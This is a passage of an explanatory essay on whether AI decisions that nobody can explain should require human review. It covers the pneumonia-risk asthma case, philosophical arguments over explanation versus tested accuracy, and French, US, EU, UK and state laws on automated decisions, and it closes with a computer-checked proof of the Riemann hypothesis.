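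Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. Researchers usually test a model by holding back some patient records and comparing its predictions with what happened to those patients. But the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care and had mostly survived, so a prediction of low risk was correct. A larger test of the same kind would only have confirmed that prediction. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) says such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care, while a hospital needs to know what would happen without that care.

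A trial that let the network decide admissions could have revealed the danger, but only by harming patients. It would be safer to add asthma to a patient's record and watch the predicted risk fall. This is possible even with a black box, but someone has to think of trying asthma. The team could have corrected the network for that one pattern, but according to *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), the team worried about other bad patterns that the readable rules had missed. That worry was reasonable, because in a newer interpretable model, a history of chest pain or heart disease also seemed to lower the risk.

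The third premise therefore holds for errors present in both the training data and the test data, but not for every error, since the regulator in the iTutorGroup case found age discrimination by comparing results. The team found the asthma pattern because it had a readable model of the same records and doctors who knew that asthma was dangerous, not because anyone had explained the neural network or reviewed its predictions one at a time. Its decision not to deploy the network at all was the strictest version of the rule. Instead, it used logistic regression, in which it could easily adjust the weight given to asthma.

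### What a person can add

Suppose the hospital had used the network and asked a doctor to review each prediction. A doctor who examined an asthmatic patient and formed an independent opinion would have admitted her whatever her score, without needing an explanation. Another doctor, seeing the same unexplained score, might have assumed that the network had already taken her asthma into account, and sent her home. Whether the fourth premise is true depends on the knowledge and judgment the reviewer adds, and on how reviewers behave in practice, which has to be measured.

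Supplying reasons is harder than catching errors. Suppose a loan officer reviews the model's refusal, agrees with it and writes to the applicant that her debts are too high. Whether that is the real reason depends on what the officer would have done if the model had approved her. If the officer would have approved her too, the model's answer changed the officer's decision and the letter doesn't mention it, so the officer's decision is unexplained as well as the model's. If the officer would have refused her anyway, the letter gives the real reason, but the model made no difference.

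Stewart uses a similar argument against organisations that say a member of staff reached the same conclusion independently. If the score influenced that person, the organisation has to explain the score, and if it did not, it is unclear why the organisation uses the system.

An officer can avoid this problem by deciding the case without seeing the model's answer. Any reasons the officer then gives are at least reasons for the decision the woman received. But the bank loses any information in the model's answer that the officer lacks, and that loss has to be counted under the fifth premise.

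A person can also consider information that the model has no input for, such as a signed contract for a better job that starts next month. Freiesleben and colleagues show that an ideal predictor with extra information makes no more mistakes on average than an ideal predictor without it. Loan officers are not ideal predictors, so this does not guarantee that they will improve on the model, but it is a good reason to let them consider new evidence. But the contract would matter just as much if the bank could explain its refusal perfectly, so this is an argument for letting everyone appeal, not just people whose decisions cannot be explained.

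### Whether algorithms should meet a higher standard

The officer's stated reasons may not be the real ones even when no model is involved. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People are often mistaken about their own motives and make up a justification afterwards. The paper quotes a researcher who thinks a large part of a human credit check comes down to the first few seconds and whether the officer likes the applicant.

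Zerilli and colleagues believe there should be a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but only the kind of explanation we accept from people. That is usually a few sentences about the considerations that favoured the decision, without a description of the mechanism that produced it. On this view, a rule that sends every unexplained decision to a person applies a double standard, because the person's mind is largely a black box as well.

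Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. An automatic system pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor sent it the wrong angle. To prevent the next crash, engineers have to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high, as we might say of a pilot, would not help them. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people choose how to build an algorithm and can change it far more easily than a brain, so they are more responsible for what it does. They treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations can override, such as when it would block a valuable breakthrough.

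Supporters of mandatory intervention doubt that an AI decision can always be explained the way people explain their own, by giving reasons. An image-recognition network may depend on a mathematical combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. Nobody can then truthfully give a reason for the network's answer, and a simplified account might be wrong in ways that nobody can check.

The two sides have different uses for an explanation in mind. An engineer looking for a bad sensor, or a doctor looking for something like the asthma pattern, has to know how the system works. For this purpose, it is fair to ask more of a model than of one loan officer, because the model will repeat a mistake in every similar case. The woman refused a loan needs only the ordinary sort of reason that Zerilli and colleagues describe, provided that it is faithful. The bank may find this easier to check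 with a model, since it can rerun her application with a higher income, while an officer who has already met her cannot assess her afresh.

A higher standard for algorithms therefore supports more testing and more disclosure by the people who build them, but it does not show that an officer's decision would be any easier to explain. People can, however, question an officer. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog recommends keeping the existing human standard for public agencies that use AI, partly because the agency then remains fully responsible for the decision and people can ask about it in ordinary language. Being able to ask is an advantage over receiving a score, but the official who answers still has to know why the application failed.

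### Robbins's objection

The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to requiring explanations from AI as such. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He would demand an explanation if his daughter hit her brother but would not mind if she had none for suddenly dancing, and nobody would conclude from the first case that children in general must be explicable.

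The rule already reflects much of this point because it covers only high-stakes decisions. But if Robbins is right, the rule should apply equally to a loan officer who rejects applicants on a hunch, and its supporters would have to explain why someone else must step in only when a machine makes the unexplained refusal.

Decisions that need no explanation are also harder to identify than Robbins suggests. He would let an algorithm classify moles without one because a "malignant" label leads only to a biopsy. But a mistaken "benign" label could leave a cancer untreated. He mentions that the algorithm performed poorly on dark skin, and argues convincingly that this is a separate problem from opacity. Comparing results across patients revealed the poor performance, which an explanation of one patient's result would not have done.

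Robbins's other objection is that requiring explanations leads to a catch-22. An explanation is useful to a reviewer only if the reviewer already knows which reasons are acceptable. A loan officer, for example, would accept a high debt-to-income ratio as a reason to refuse a loan, but not the applicant's height or the colour of her neighbours' skin. But a bank that already knows the acceptable reasons could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation, such as refusing a loan. His position is stricter than the rule because the bank could not use a black box for loans at all, so no one would have to step in.

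People can know which reasons are acceptable without knowing how to use them. A bank may be confident that income, debts and past payments are all legitimate reasons and still not know how much debt is too much for someone with an irregular income and a perfect payment record. Machine learning can find this out from thousands of earlier loans. Recognising a bad reason is also much easier than listing all the good ones in advance. The doctors in the pneumonia project could question the asthma rule as soon as they saw it, though nobody had thought to write a rule against it.

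Robbins's argument is stronger when the model's reason is unfamiliar. He imagines a diagnostic model that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor could not tell whether this was nonsense or a discovery, so researchers would have to test it, and if they confirmed it, programmers could add it to an ordinary program. That might take years, and the doctor has to treat the patient now. Even a faithful explanation would not tell the doctor whether to override the model. The fourth premise is doubtful here because nobody, including a human reviewer, yet knows whether the reason is a good one.

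Robbins also thinks the explanation should go to the person using the algorithm, who has to be able to overrule it. He says an applicant could not judge whether her debts were high enough to justify a refusal. That may be true, but she could still notice that the debts were not hers, or start paying them off. Cheon (2025) argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that explanations should both give the people affected good grounds for trust and protect the autonomy of those who decide.

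Robbins offers a choice between opaque learning systems and handwritten rules, which omits models that learn from data and remain readable. The pneumonia project had such a model in the 1990s, which found rules in the patients' records. The researchers could delete a dangerous rule once a doctor had pointed it out. The model's predictions were less accurate than the network's.

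## Laws that tie automated decisions to explanation or human review

Robbins would keep machine learning out of any decision that needs an explanation. French law comes close to this for public bodies, which may let an algorithm alone decide someone's case only if they can explain how it did so. Most other laws on automated decisions require human involvement for reasons other than a missing explanation. Some apply when nobody took part in the decision, even if the organisation can fully explain it. Others apply because of the decision's subject, such as credit or work. Depending on where they live, loan applicants may therefore have a right to human review of a refusal that the bank has fully explained, but not of one that nobody can explain.

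### A missing explanation in France

From 1978, French law prohibited public services from deciding individual cases by computer alone. France's ombudsman, the Defender of Rights (2024), reports in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* that in 2018 the government wanted to relax the ban because it saw little need for an official to check mass calculations such as income tax. Parliament agreed, but a group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, to strike down the change. They argued that some algorithms revise the rules they apply, so officials might not know which rules had decided a case.

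France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), but only because of the conditions attached to it. An authority must have enough control over an algorithm, and over any changes to it, to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to their case. The Council therefore concluded that an authority cannot base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

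The Council dealt with secrecy in the same way. The authority has to say that it used an algorithm and, if the person asks, describe the algorithm's main characteristics. If it cannot describe how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not base the decision on the algorithm alone.

Other conditions apply regardless of how good the explanation is. If someone appeals to the authority, it must make a new decision that does not rest exclusively on the algorithm, and a court can demand details of how the algorithm works. An authority also may not fully automate a decision if the algorithm uses sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin.

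Under this version of the rule, the authority judges the whole system before using it. But the rule still allows many uses of black boxes, because it does not apply to private banks or stop an official from using an unexplained score as one consideration among several. It also allows machine learning. A benefits office could train a model on old cases, test it, and approve every later version, so that the model never revised its own rules without the office's control. But if the model were a large neural network, the office would still have to explain in detail how it had treated each claimant. The Council did not say how much detail is enough, so its condition is as hard to apply to deep learning as the House of Lords committee's demand for a full and satisfactory explanation.

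Authorities can avoid the question if a person takes part in the decision, and two school and university admissions systems show how small that part can be. French students apply to university through Parcoursup, a national website. Each institution ranks its applicants, often using the education ministry's algorithm or its own. The official *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes the Constitutional Council's ruling on a challenge by the student union UNEF about access to these algorithms. The Council held that the decisions could not rest exclusively on an algorithm, because an admissions board and then the head of the institution had to assess each application on its merits. It also required institutions to publish their criteria after the admissions round and say how far they had used algorithms.

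The Defender of Rights doubts that boards can do what the Council described. In 2018, one Paris university received 14,777 applications for its law degree. Boards have about a month to decide, so that board would have had to assess nearly 500 applications a day, weekends included. A senator said that at another Paris university, the algorithm's first ranking had eliminated a significant proportion of applicants without any human involvement.

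In the other system, Affelnet, an algorithm helps to allocate places at upper secondary schools. The regional director of education is responsible for the decisions and has a committee to help. In 2021, Affelnet rejected every choice made by a girl with good grades. Her parents asked to see the information behind the decision and found a score of 0.000 for her school assessments. The education authority corrected the mistake but could not tell the Defender of Rights whether the committee had been involved. The Defender concluded that the decision had been entirely automatic, and suspects that many others were too.

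The parents needed to see only one number to find this error, not an explanation of a complicated model. The girl already had human review on paper, but she would have lost her place if her parents had trusted it.

According to the Defender, an official who habitually presses "confirm" without checking anything does not count as human involvement. An official might instead do the same task as the algorithm and, if the results differ, choose between them. The Defender wants binding criteria for what counts, and also considers an alternative test proposed by the legal scholar Liane Huttner. Under her test, a decision is fully automated if the algorithm's result is clear, precise and complete enough to apply directly. If a benefits model outputs "refuse", the decision would then fall under the stricter rules even if officials signed the letter.

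French law already requires an authority that used an algorithm in a decision to tell the person affected, on request, how far and in what way the algorithm contributed, what data and settings it used, and what operations it carried out, unless this would reveal a protected secret. The duty applies whether or not an official took part. Adding an official can therefore free an authority from the restrictions on unexplainable algorithms, but not from this duty.

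### A missing explanation in American credit law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse credit to state the principal reasons or tell applicants how to get them. Saying that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied the regulation to black-box models in a circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy,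 which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

The CFPB gave two purposes for the duty, which are close to the two reasons for the rule. Lenders who know they will have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. Applicants who learn the reasons can improve their credit or correct wrong information the lender relied on.

In May 2025, under a new administration, the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave general reasons for the withdrawals and no specific objection to the circular. It wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it thought nobody had good reason to rely on non-binding guidance. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

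Lenders remain bound by the Act and by Regulation B. The CFPB amended the regulation in July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons lenders give for refusals. The agency's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, still requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that cannot identify the factors its model used cannot send an accurate notice, so using that model to refuse someone still breaks the regulation, as the circular said.

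The withdrawal affects enforcement more. The CFPB announced that it would not prioritise action against companies for departing from withdrawn guidance. But other federal regulators share its authority over banks, and applicants can sue under the Act.

The CFPB may also have reversed its position. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a mortgage risk company, describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 that restates the duty. Its number and content are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that Liput may have confused the two. Lenders have to give accurate reasons whether or not the new circular exists.

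According to the CFPB commentary, a lender's stated reasons need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, or the age of the applicant's car without explaining what that has to do with repaying a loan. The woman whose neighbours had defaulted could receive a lawful notice that listed her address as a reason without justifying its use, although other parts of the Act might still prohibit the lender from using it. An applicant refused because of her income would not learn how much more she needed to earn.

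Involving a loan officer does not get a lender out of the duty. If the officer alone decides, the reasons must relate to what the officer actually reviewed. The commentary also covers lenders that use both a scoring system and a person:

- If the scoring system leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors it scored.
- If the applicant passes the scoring but an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review.
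- If the score falls in a grey area and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both.

An officer who only signs the model's refusal therefore cannot replace the actual reasons for it with more respectable ones. But the Act does not require an officer to be involved, so a bank can refuse every applicant automatically as long as it gives each of them accurate reasons.

### Decisions made without a person

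Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

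Whether Article 22 applies does not depend on whether anyone can explain the decision. If software rejected a loan applicant using the two simple rules from earlier, about missed payments and the size of repayments, anyone could follow its reasoning, but the applicant could still ask for a person to review the decision. If a loan officer really makes the decision and an unexplained score is one consideration, Article 22 may not apply.

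In *SCHUFA*, the EU Court of Justice limited one way to avoid the rules on automated decisions by treating a credit score as such a decision. Otherwise, the agency could have said that it only supplied a number, and the bank could have said that its own staff made the decision. France's Defender of Rights asks whether the same reasoning applies to the risk scores that family allowance offices use to choose which claimants to investigate. These scores do not stop anyone's payments, but they can determine who has to prove that they are entitled to them.

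In February 2025, the Court ruled in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and CK wanted to know how the check worked. The Court held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough.

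A company can give a counterfactual of this kind without understanding its model, so the judgment requires less insight into the mechanism than the French ruling seems to. It still gives people more than American law does, because CK could learn what would have changed the answer. A French authority may not let a secret algorithm decide alone. Under the judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

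Companies could easily avoid Article 22 if any human signature counted as human involvement. In 2023, a Dutch appeal court considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that the company had not shown their involvement was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated.

British law now includes a similar test. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR treat a decision as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. One factor is how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using someone's data to evaluate or predict things about them. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The articles' safeguards have been in force since February 2026.

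The British articles are also more permissive than Article 22 in that they generally let an organisation take significant decisions by machine without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data. The organisation must still inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank can therefore refuse a loan automatically and involve a loan officer only if the applicant asks.

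In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction. Its draft would rewrite Article 22 as a list of the cases in which organisations may automate decisions. It would also clarify that a bank can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, which did not change Article 22.

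### Decisions on particular subjects

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight depending on a system's purpose. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for credit, employment, education, public benefits and the courts. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the Defender of Rights, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

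Article 14 requires oversight of interpretable credit models as well as neural networks. It does not generally require anyone to approve each output, so a bank could comply while its system refused most applicants automatically, as long as a competent person could step in. The Act is stricter about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

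Article 86 gives people affected by a high-risk system a right to an explanation. They can ask the organisation to describe clearly the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right also covers decisions that a person, such as a loan officer, makes on the basis of an AI output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

Applicants will have to wait for most of this. The duties for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

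A system used in one of the listed fields can also escape the high-risk category if, for instance, it does only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for someone else's assessment. The Defender of Rights worries that public bodies will use this exemption to avoid the safeguards. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so most credit scoring should stay in the category. Bauer reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer before the decision does not take a system out of the category if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output.

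Loan applicants in the EU will have a right to human intervention without waiting for the AI Act. Article 18 of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 through each country's own legislation, grants this right whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The directive defines human intervention as the right to get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, to express a point of view, and to ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

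The word "involves" makes this much broader than Article 22, because it covers decisions in which an officer used a score as well as fully automated ones. The directive also makes the explanation part of the human intervention, so a lender cannot comply by referring the applicant to an employee who does not know how the score was produced.

Two American states also have laws covering particular kinds of automated decisions. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a bank will have to disclose that it used AI, show a rejected customer all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let her correct any errors. A customer could then spot someone else's debt on her file even if the model could not be explained. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the definition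 of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS reports in *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). California's SB 947, signed in September 2026 and applying from July 2027, requires human involvement when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

### Whether adding a person is enough

Only the French ruling makes the requirement for human involvement depend on whether a decision can be explained. It applies only to public bodies, and it requires someone to take part in the decision but does not require an official to decide the case again. American credit law also penalises a failure to explain, but handing the decision to a person would not by itself satisfy the law, since an officer who could not give accurate reasons would break the same regulation. The other laws may require a person to be available, or to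 review the decision, even when the explanation is excellent.

Lawmakers may have preferred these triggers because they look easier to check. A regulator can ask a bank who made a decision or what it was about, whereas checking whether an explanation is faithful takes the kind of testing described earlier. But the records show only that someone had the job of reviewing decisions. Bauer points out that under the AI Act, an outsider can see that a company assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer could catch a mistake.

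Article 22, its British counterpart and the French ruling all require more than a nominal reviewer, but in practice someone has to discover that the reviewer did nothing. The girl's parents discovered this only because the rejections were so implausible, and an applicant with middling grades might have accepted them. A reviewer who approves every output is a warning sign, but the Defender of Rights thinks the conditions in which reviewers work must be examined as well as the statistics.

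The GDPR guarantees an explanation like CK's only for automated decisions. If a bank hires officers who make the decisions themselves, an applicant can lose that guarantee even though the model still influences the officers. The Consumer Credit Directive fills this gap for consumer loans in the EU, and Article 86 of the AI Act should fill much of it for other kinds of decisions once the high-risk duties apply.

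Laws that require an explanation when AI influences a decision are harder to evade than laws that require one only when no person is involved. Under Regulation B, the Consumer Credit Directive, Article 86 and the French duty to give information, a bank or public body cannot avoid explaining a decision by having a person sign it. These laws are also better at giving people usable reasons than a rule requiring human intervention in unexplainable decisions would be, because they do not accept a person's involvement in place of an explanation. Whether mandatory review catches errors depends on what reviewers do with the cases they receive.

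| Law | Trigger | Consequence | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| French decision 2018-765 DC | A public body cannot explain or disclose how its algorithm works | The algorithm may not decide alone | June 2018 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusal of credit | Specific and accurate reasons, with no human required | Since the 1970s |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A serious decision based solely on automated processing | Allowed only under exceptions, usually with a right to human intervention | May 2018 |
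| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A serious decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, and human intervention on request | February 2026 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Automated processing in a credit assessment | Explanation and human review on request | 20 November 2026 |
| Colorado's amended AI law | AI used in decisions such as lending | Disclosure of AI use and data, and a way to correct errors | 1 January 2027 |
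| California's SB 947 | Automated systems used to discipline or dismiss workers | Human involvement | July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | Use of a system in a listed high-risk field | Oversight by people able to override it, and an explanation on request | 2 December 2027 |

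## Whether tested accuracy can replace an explanation

None of these laws makes an exception for very accurate models. But medical regulators approve drugs that nobody can fully explain if trials show that they are safe and work, and some philosophers think hospitals should judge AI in the same way. If they are right, good test results can replace an explanation, so the lack of one is not enough reason to require human intervention.

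### The explanation view and the validation view

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) defines the two sides of the debate. On the explanation view, a doctor is justified in using a black box's output only if she gets a post-hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced it. On the validation view, she is justified if the system has been validated to the safety and reliability standards for drugs and medical devices. Validation means testing a system's accuracy and effects on cases like those it will decide.

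The two views differ only on systems that have passed the tests but that nobody can explain. A doctor could also reject both views because she thinks that test results are not enough, but that a second scan would be as good as an explanation.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for testing in 2019. He starts from the fact that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they are still not sure why lithium stabilises mood.

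He then argues that the explanations doctors do have are often wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. Many women had bigger operations than they needed because their doctors relied on the theory before it had been tested.

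London concludes that where people know little about causes, test results are better evidence than explanations. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes London's warning that if hospitals choose a less accurate model because they can explain it, doctors will miss some diseases and send other patients for unnecessary tests.

According to *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023), London wants AI to be held to the same standards as other treatments, preferably in randomised trials, and shown to benefit patients. High accuracy on stored records would not be enough for him. The pneumonia network would have failed this test because nobody had measured how patients fared when it decided whom to admit.

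The comparison with drugs works less well outside medicine. A loan applicant has no choice about being rejected, whereas a patient can decline to take aspirin.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that regulators should not require post-hoc explanations, which a hospital might add to the most accurate model to avoid choosing between accuracy and explainability. They think post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works, because the explanations only approximate the model. Changing a few pixels in a scan may produce a quite different explanation. Requiring explanations would also exclude models too complicated to approximate well, which could reduce accuracy in fields such as image recognition and genetics.

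Holm replies that a simplified account can still explain something. The ideal gas law is not exactly true of any real gas, but it helps people understand how gases behave. However, scientists trust that law because they have tested it and know roughly where it fails. Holm accepts that post-hoc explanations still have to reach that standard, so the explanation view depends on testing too.

Babic and colleagues would prefer well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices, that measure how a system performs when its intended users operate it. American regulators rarely asked for such trials at the time. The Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI devices through a procedure in which a company shows its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who holds the validation view therefore cannot rely on a device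 just because a regulator has cleared it.

They want a network that detects irregular heartbeats to be as accurate as possible, but they also make an exception for scarce treatments. If a system decides which patients get one of a few dialysis machines, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because the procedure has to be fair. Decisions about bail or welfare raise similar questions of fairness, so the case for relying on tested accuracy may be weaker there than in diagnosis.

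### Believing an output and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain how a doctor can be justified in believing an output that nobody can explain. It is enough that the output comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They use four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

- comparisons of its results with known solutions and experimental data
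- checks that the results do not depend on quirks of the model
- a record of how earlier uses turned out
- the judgement of experts.

Experts can rule out a model even if it does well on tests. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from pictures of their faces. It might score well on a particular set of pictures, but experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

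Grote finds this account too vague to apply. The account's formal definition requires only that a reliable system be more likely than an unreliable one to give a trustworthy result. If a hospital's old model was right 55% of the time, a new one that was right 60% of the time might count as reliable.

Durán and Jongsma themselves do not think reliability settles what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both want to keep the baby safe. Durán and Jongsma therefore want a person to stay involved in medical decisions. But someone would have to weigh those risks even if everybody fully understood the algorithm, so this argument supports human involvement in general rather than a rule specific to unexplained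 decisions.

### What test results can miss

Grote argues that test results transfer less well to new settings for AI models than for drugs. A tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, so if a trial included all the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect similar effects elsewhere. An AI model may do worse at another hospital in the same city because the staff label data differently, treat different patients or use different cameras. One model outperformed eye specialists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade.

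The staff in Thailand could see that something was wrong, but other researchers found a problem that was harder to notice. Many of the deep learning models they studied for detecting Covid-19 from chest X-rays relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders instead of signs of disease. As with the asthma pattern, ordinary tests miss this problem when the test images share the quirks of the training images.

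A post-hoc explanation might expose such a crude shortcut by highlighting the text marker. But Grote reports that some highlighting methods often produce much the same picture for a trained network as for an untrained one with random settings. He considers transparency neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places. A hospital would be safer testing the model on its own patients and repeating the tests when conditions change. Similarly, a bank that trained its model when unemployment was low should retest it in a recession.

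Testing a model on its own also cannot show how well people will use it. Buijsman describes an experiment in which participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI, and 53.9% of the time when they could revise their answers after seeing advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those who had help from an 85% accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those whose system was 75% accurate.

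Buijsman thinks explanations would help people judge when to trust a system, but the evidence he cites is mixed. Standard post-hoc explanations made little or no difference in several experiments, while explanations designed to make the system's answers easier to check improved performance in a few others. He accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these problems, nobody can object to it on the basis of results. London and Babic and colleagues can agree with much of this, since the trials they want would test doctors and AI together. The hotel experiment is also a problem for supporters of the rule, because the AI was far more accurate than the people who had the final say.

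Even a trial of doctors working with AI can measure the wrong outcome. Similarly, a bail model might accurately predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, but arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. A judge who wants to know whether the defendant is dangerous would be getting an accurate prediction of something else. People can notice this problem without understanding the model's calculations, but they need to know what its score predicts.

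Holm accepts that doctors can sometimes rely on validation alone, but argues that they need an explanation when they are supposed to decide together with the patient. In Holm's example, an AI system recommends removing both breasts of a patient with cancer. It lists the side effects, but her doctor cannot tell her why the system predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives.

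As another remedy, Durán and Jongsma had already suggested that the system rank several suitable treatments and that the patient hear about the risks of each. If the ranking is based on years of survival and the patient cares more about avoiding major surgery, she can reject the first choice without knowing how the model produced it. But she cannot learn from the ranking what about her own cancer makes a smaller operation risky.

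Buijsman would avoid the problem by using AI at an earlier stage. One system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and tests that would reduce the uncertainty. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results. They can fully explain the diagnosis even if nobody knows why the system suggested those tests.

### An unexplained proof that computers can check

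Sometimes people can check an output so thoroughly that they need neither an explanation nor a record of accuracy. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, if true, sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

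Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He did not publish a paper with the full argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), they confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, that the code compiled and that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks that also found no errors. Understanding the proof was taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers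 still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

Claude's past accuracy did not matter, because the computers checked this particular proof. Mathematicians already know that the result is true, but they still want an explanation so that they can learn from the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

The check was possible because mathematicians had agreed in advance on exactly what a proof had to establish. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), a paper from the year before, describes a project that included a formal statement of the hypothesis.

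Nobody has written an equivalent statement of what makes a loan refusal correct. Even if everyone agreed that the bank should refuse only people who would not repay, it could not find out whether the woman would have repaid, because it never lent her the money. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail likewise never learns whether he would have returned for his trial. If the bank lends or the judge releases the defendant, they find out only after the decision has taken effect. Tests on earlier borrowers can show how often a model is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about this applicant. A computer also cannot check whether her neighbours' debts are a fair reason to refuse her.

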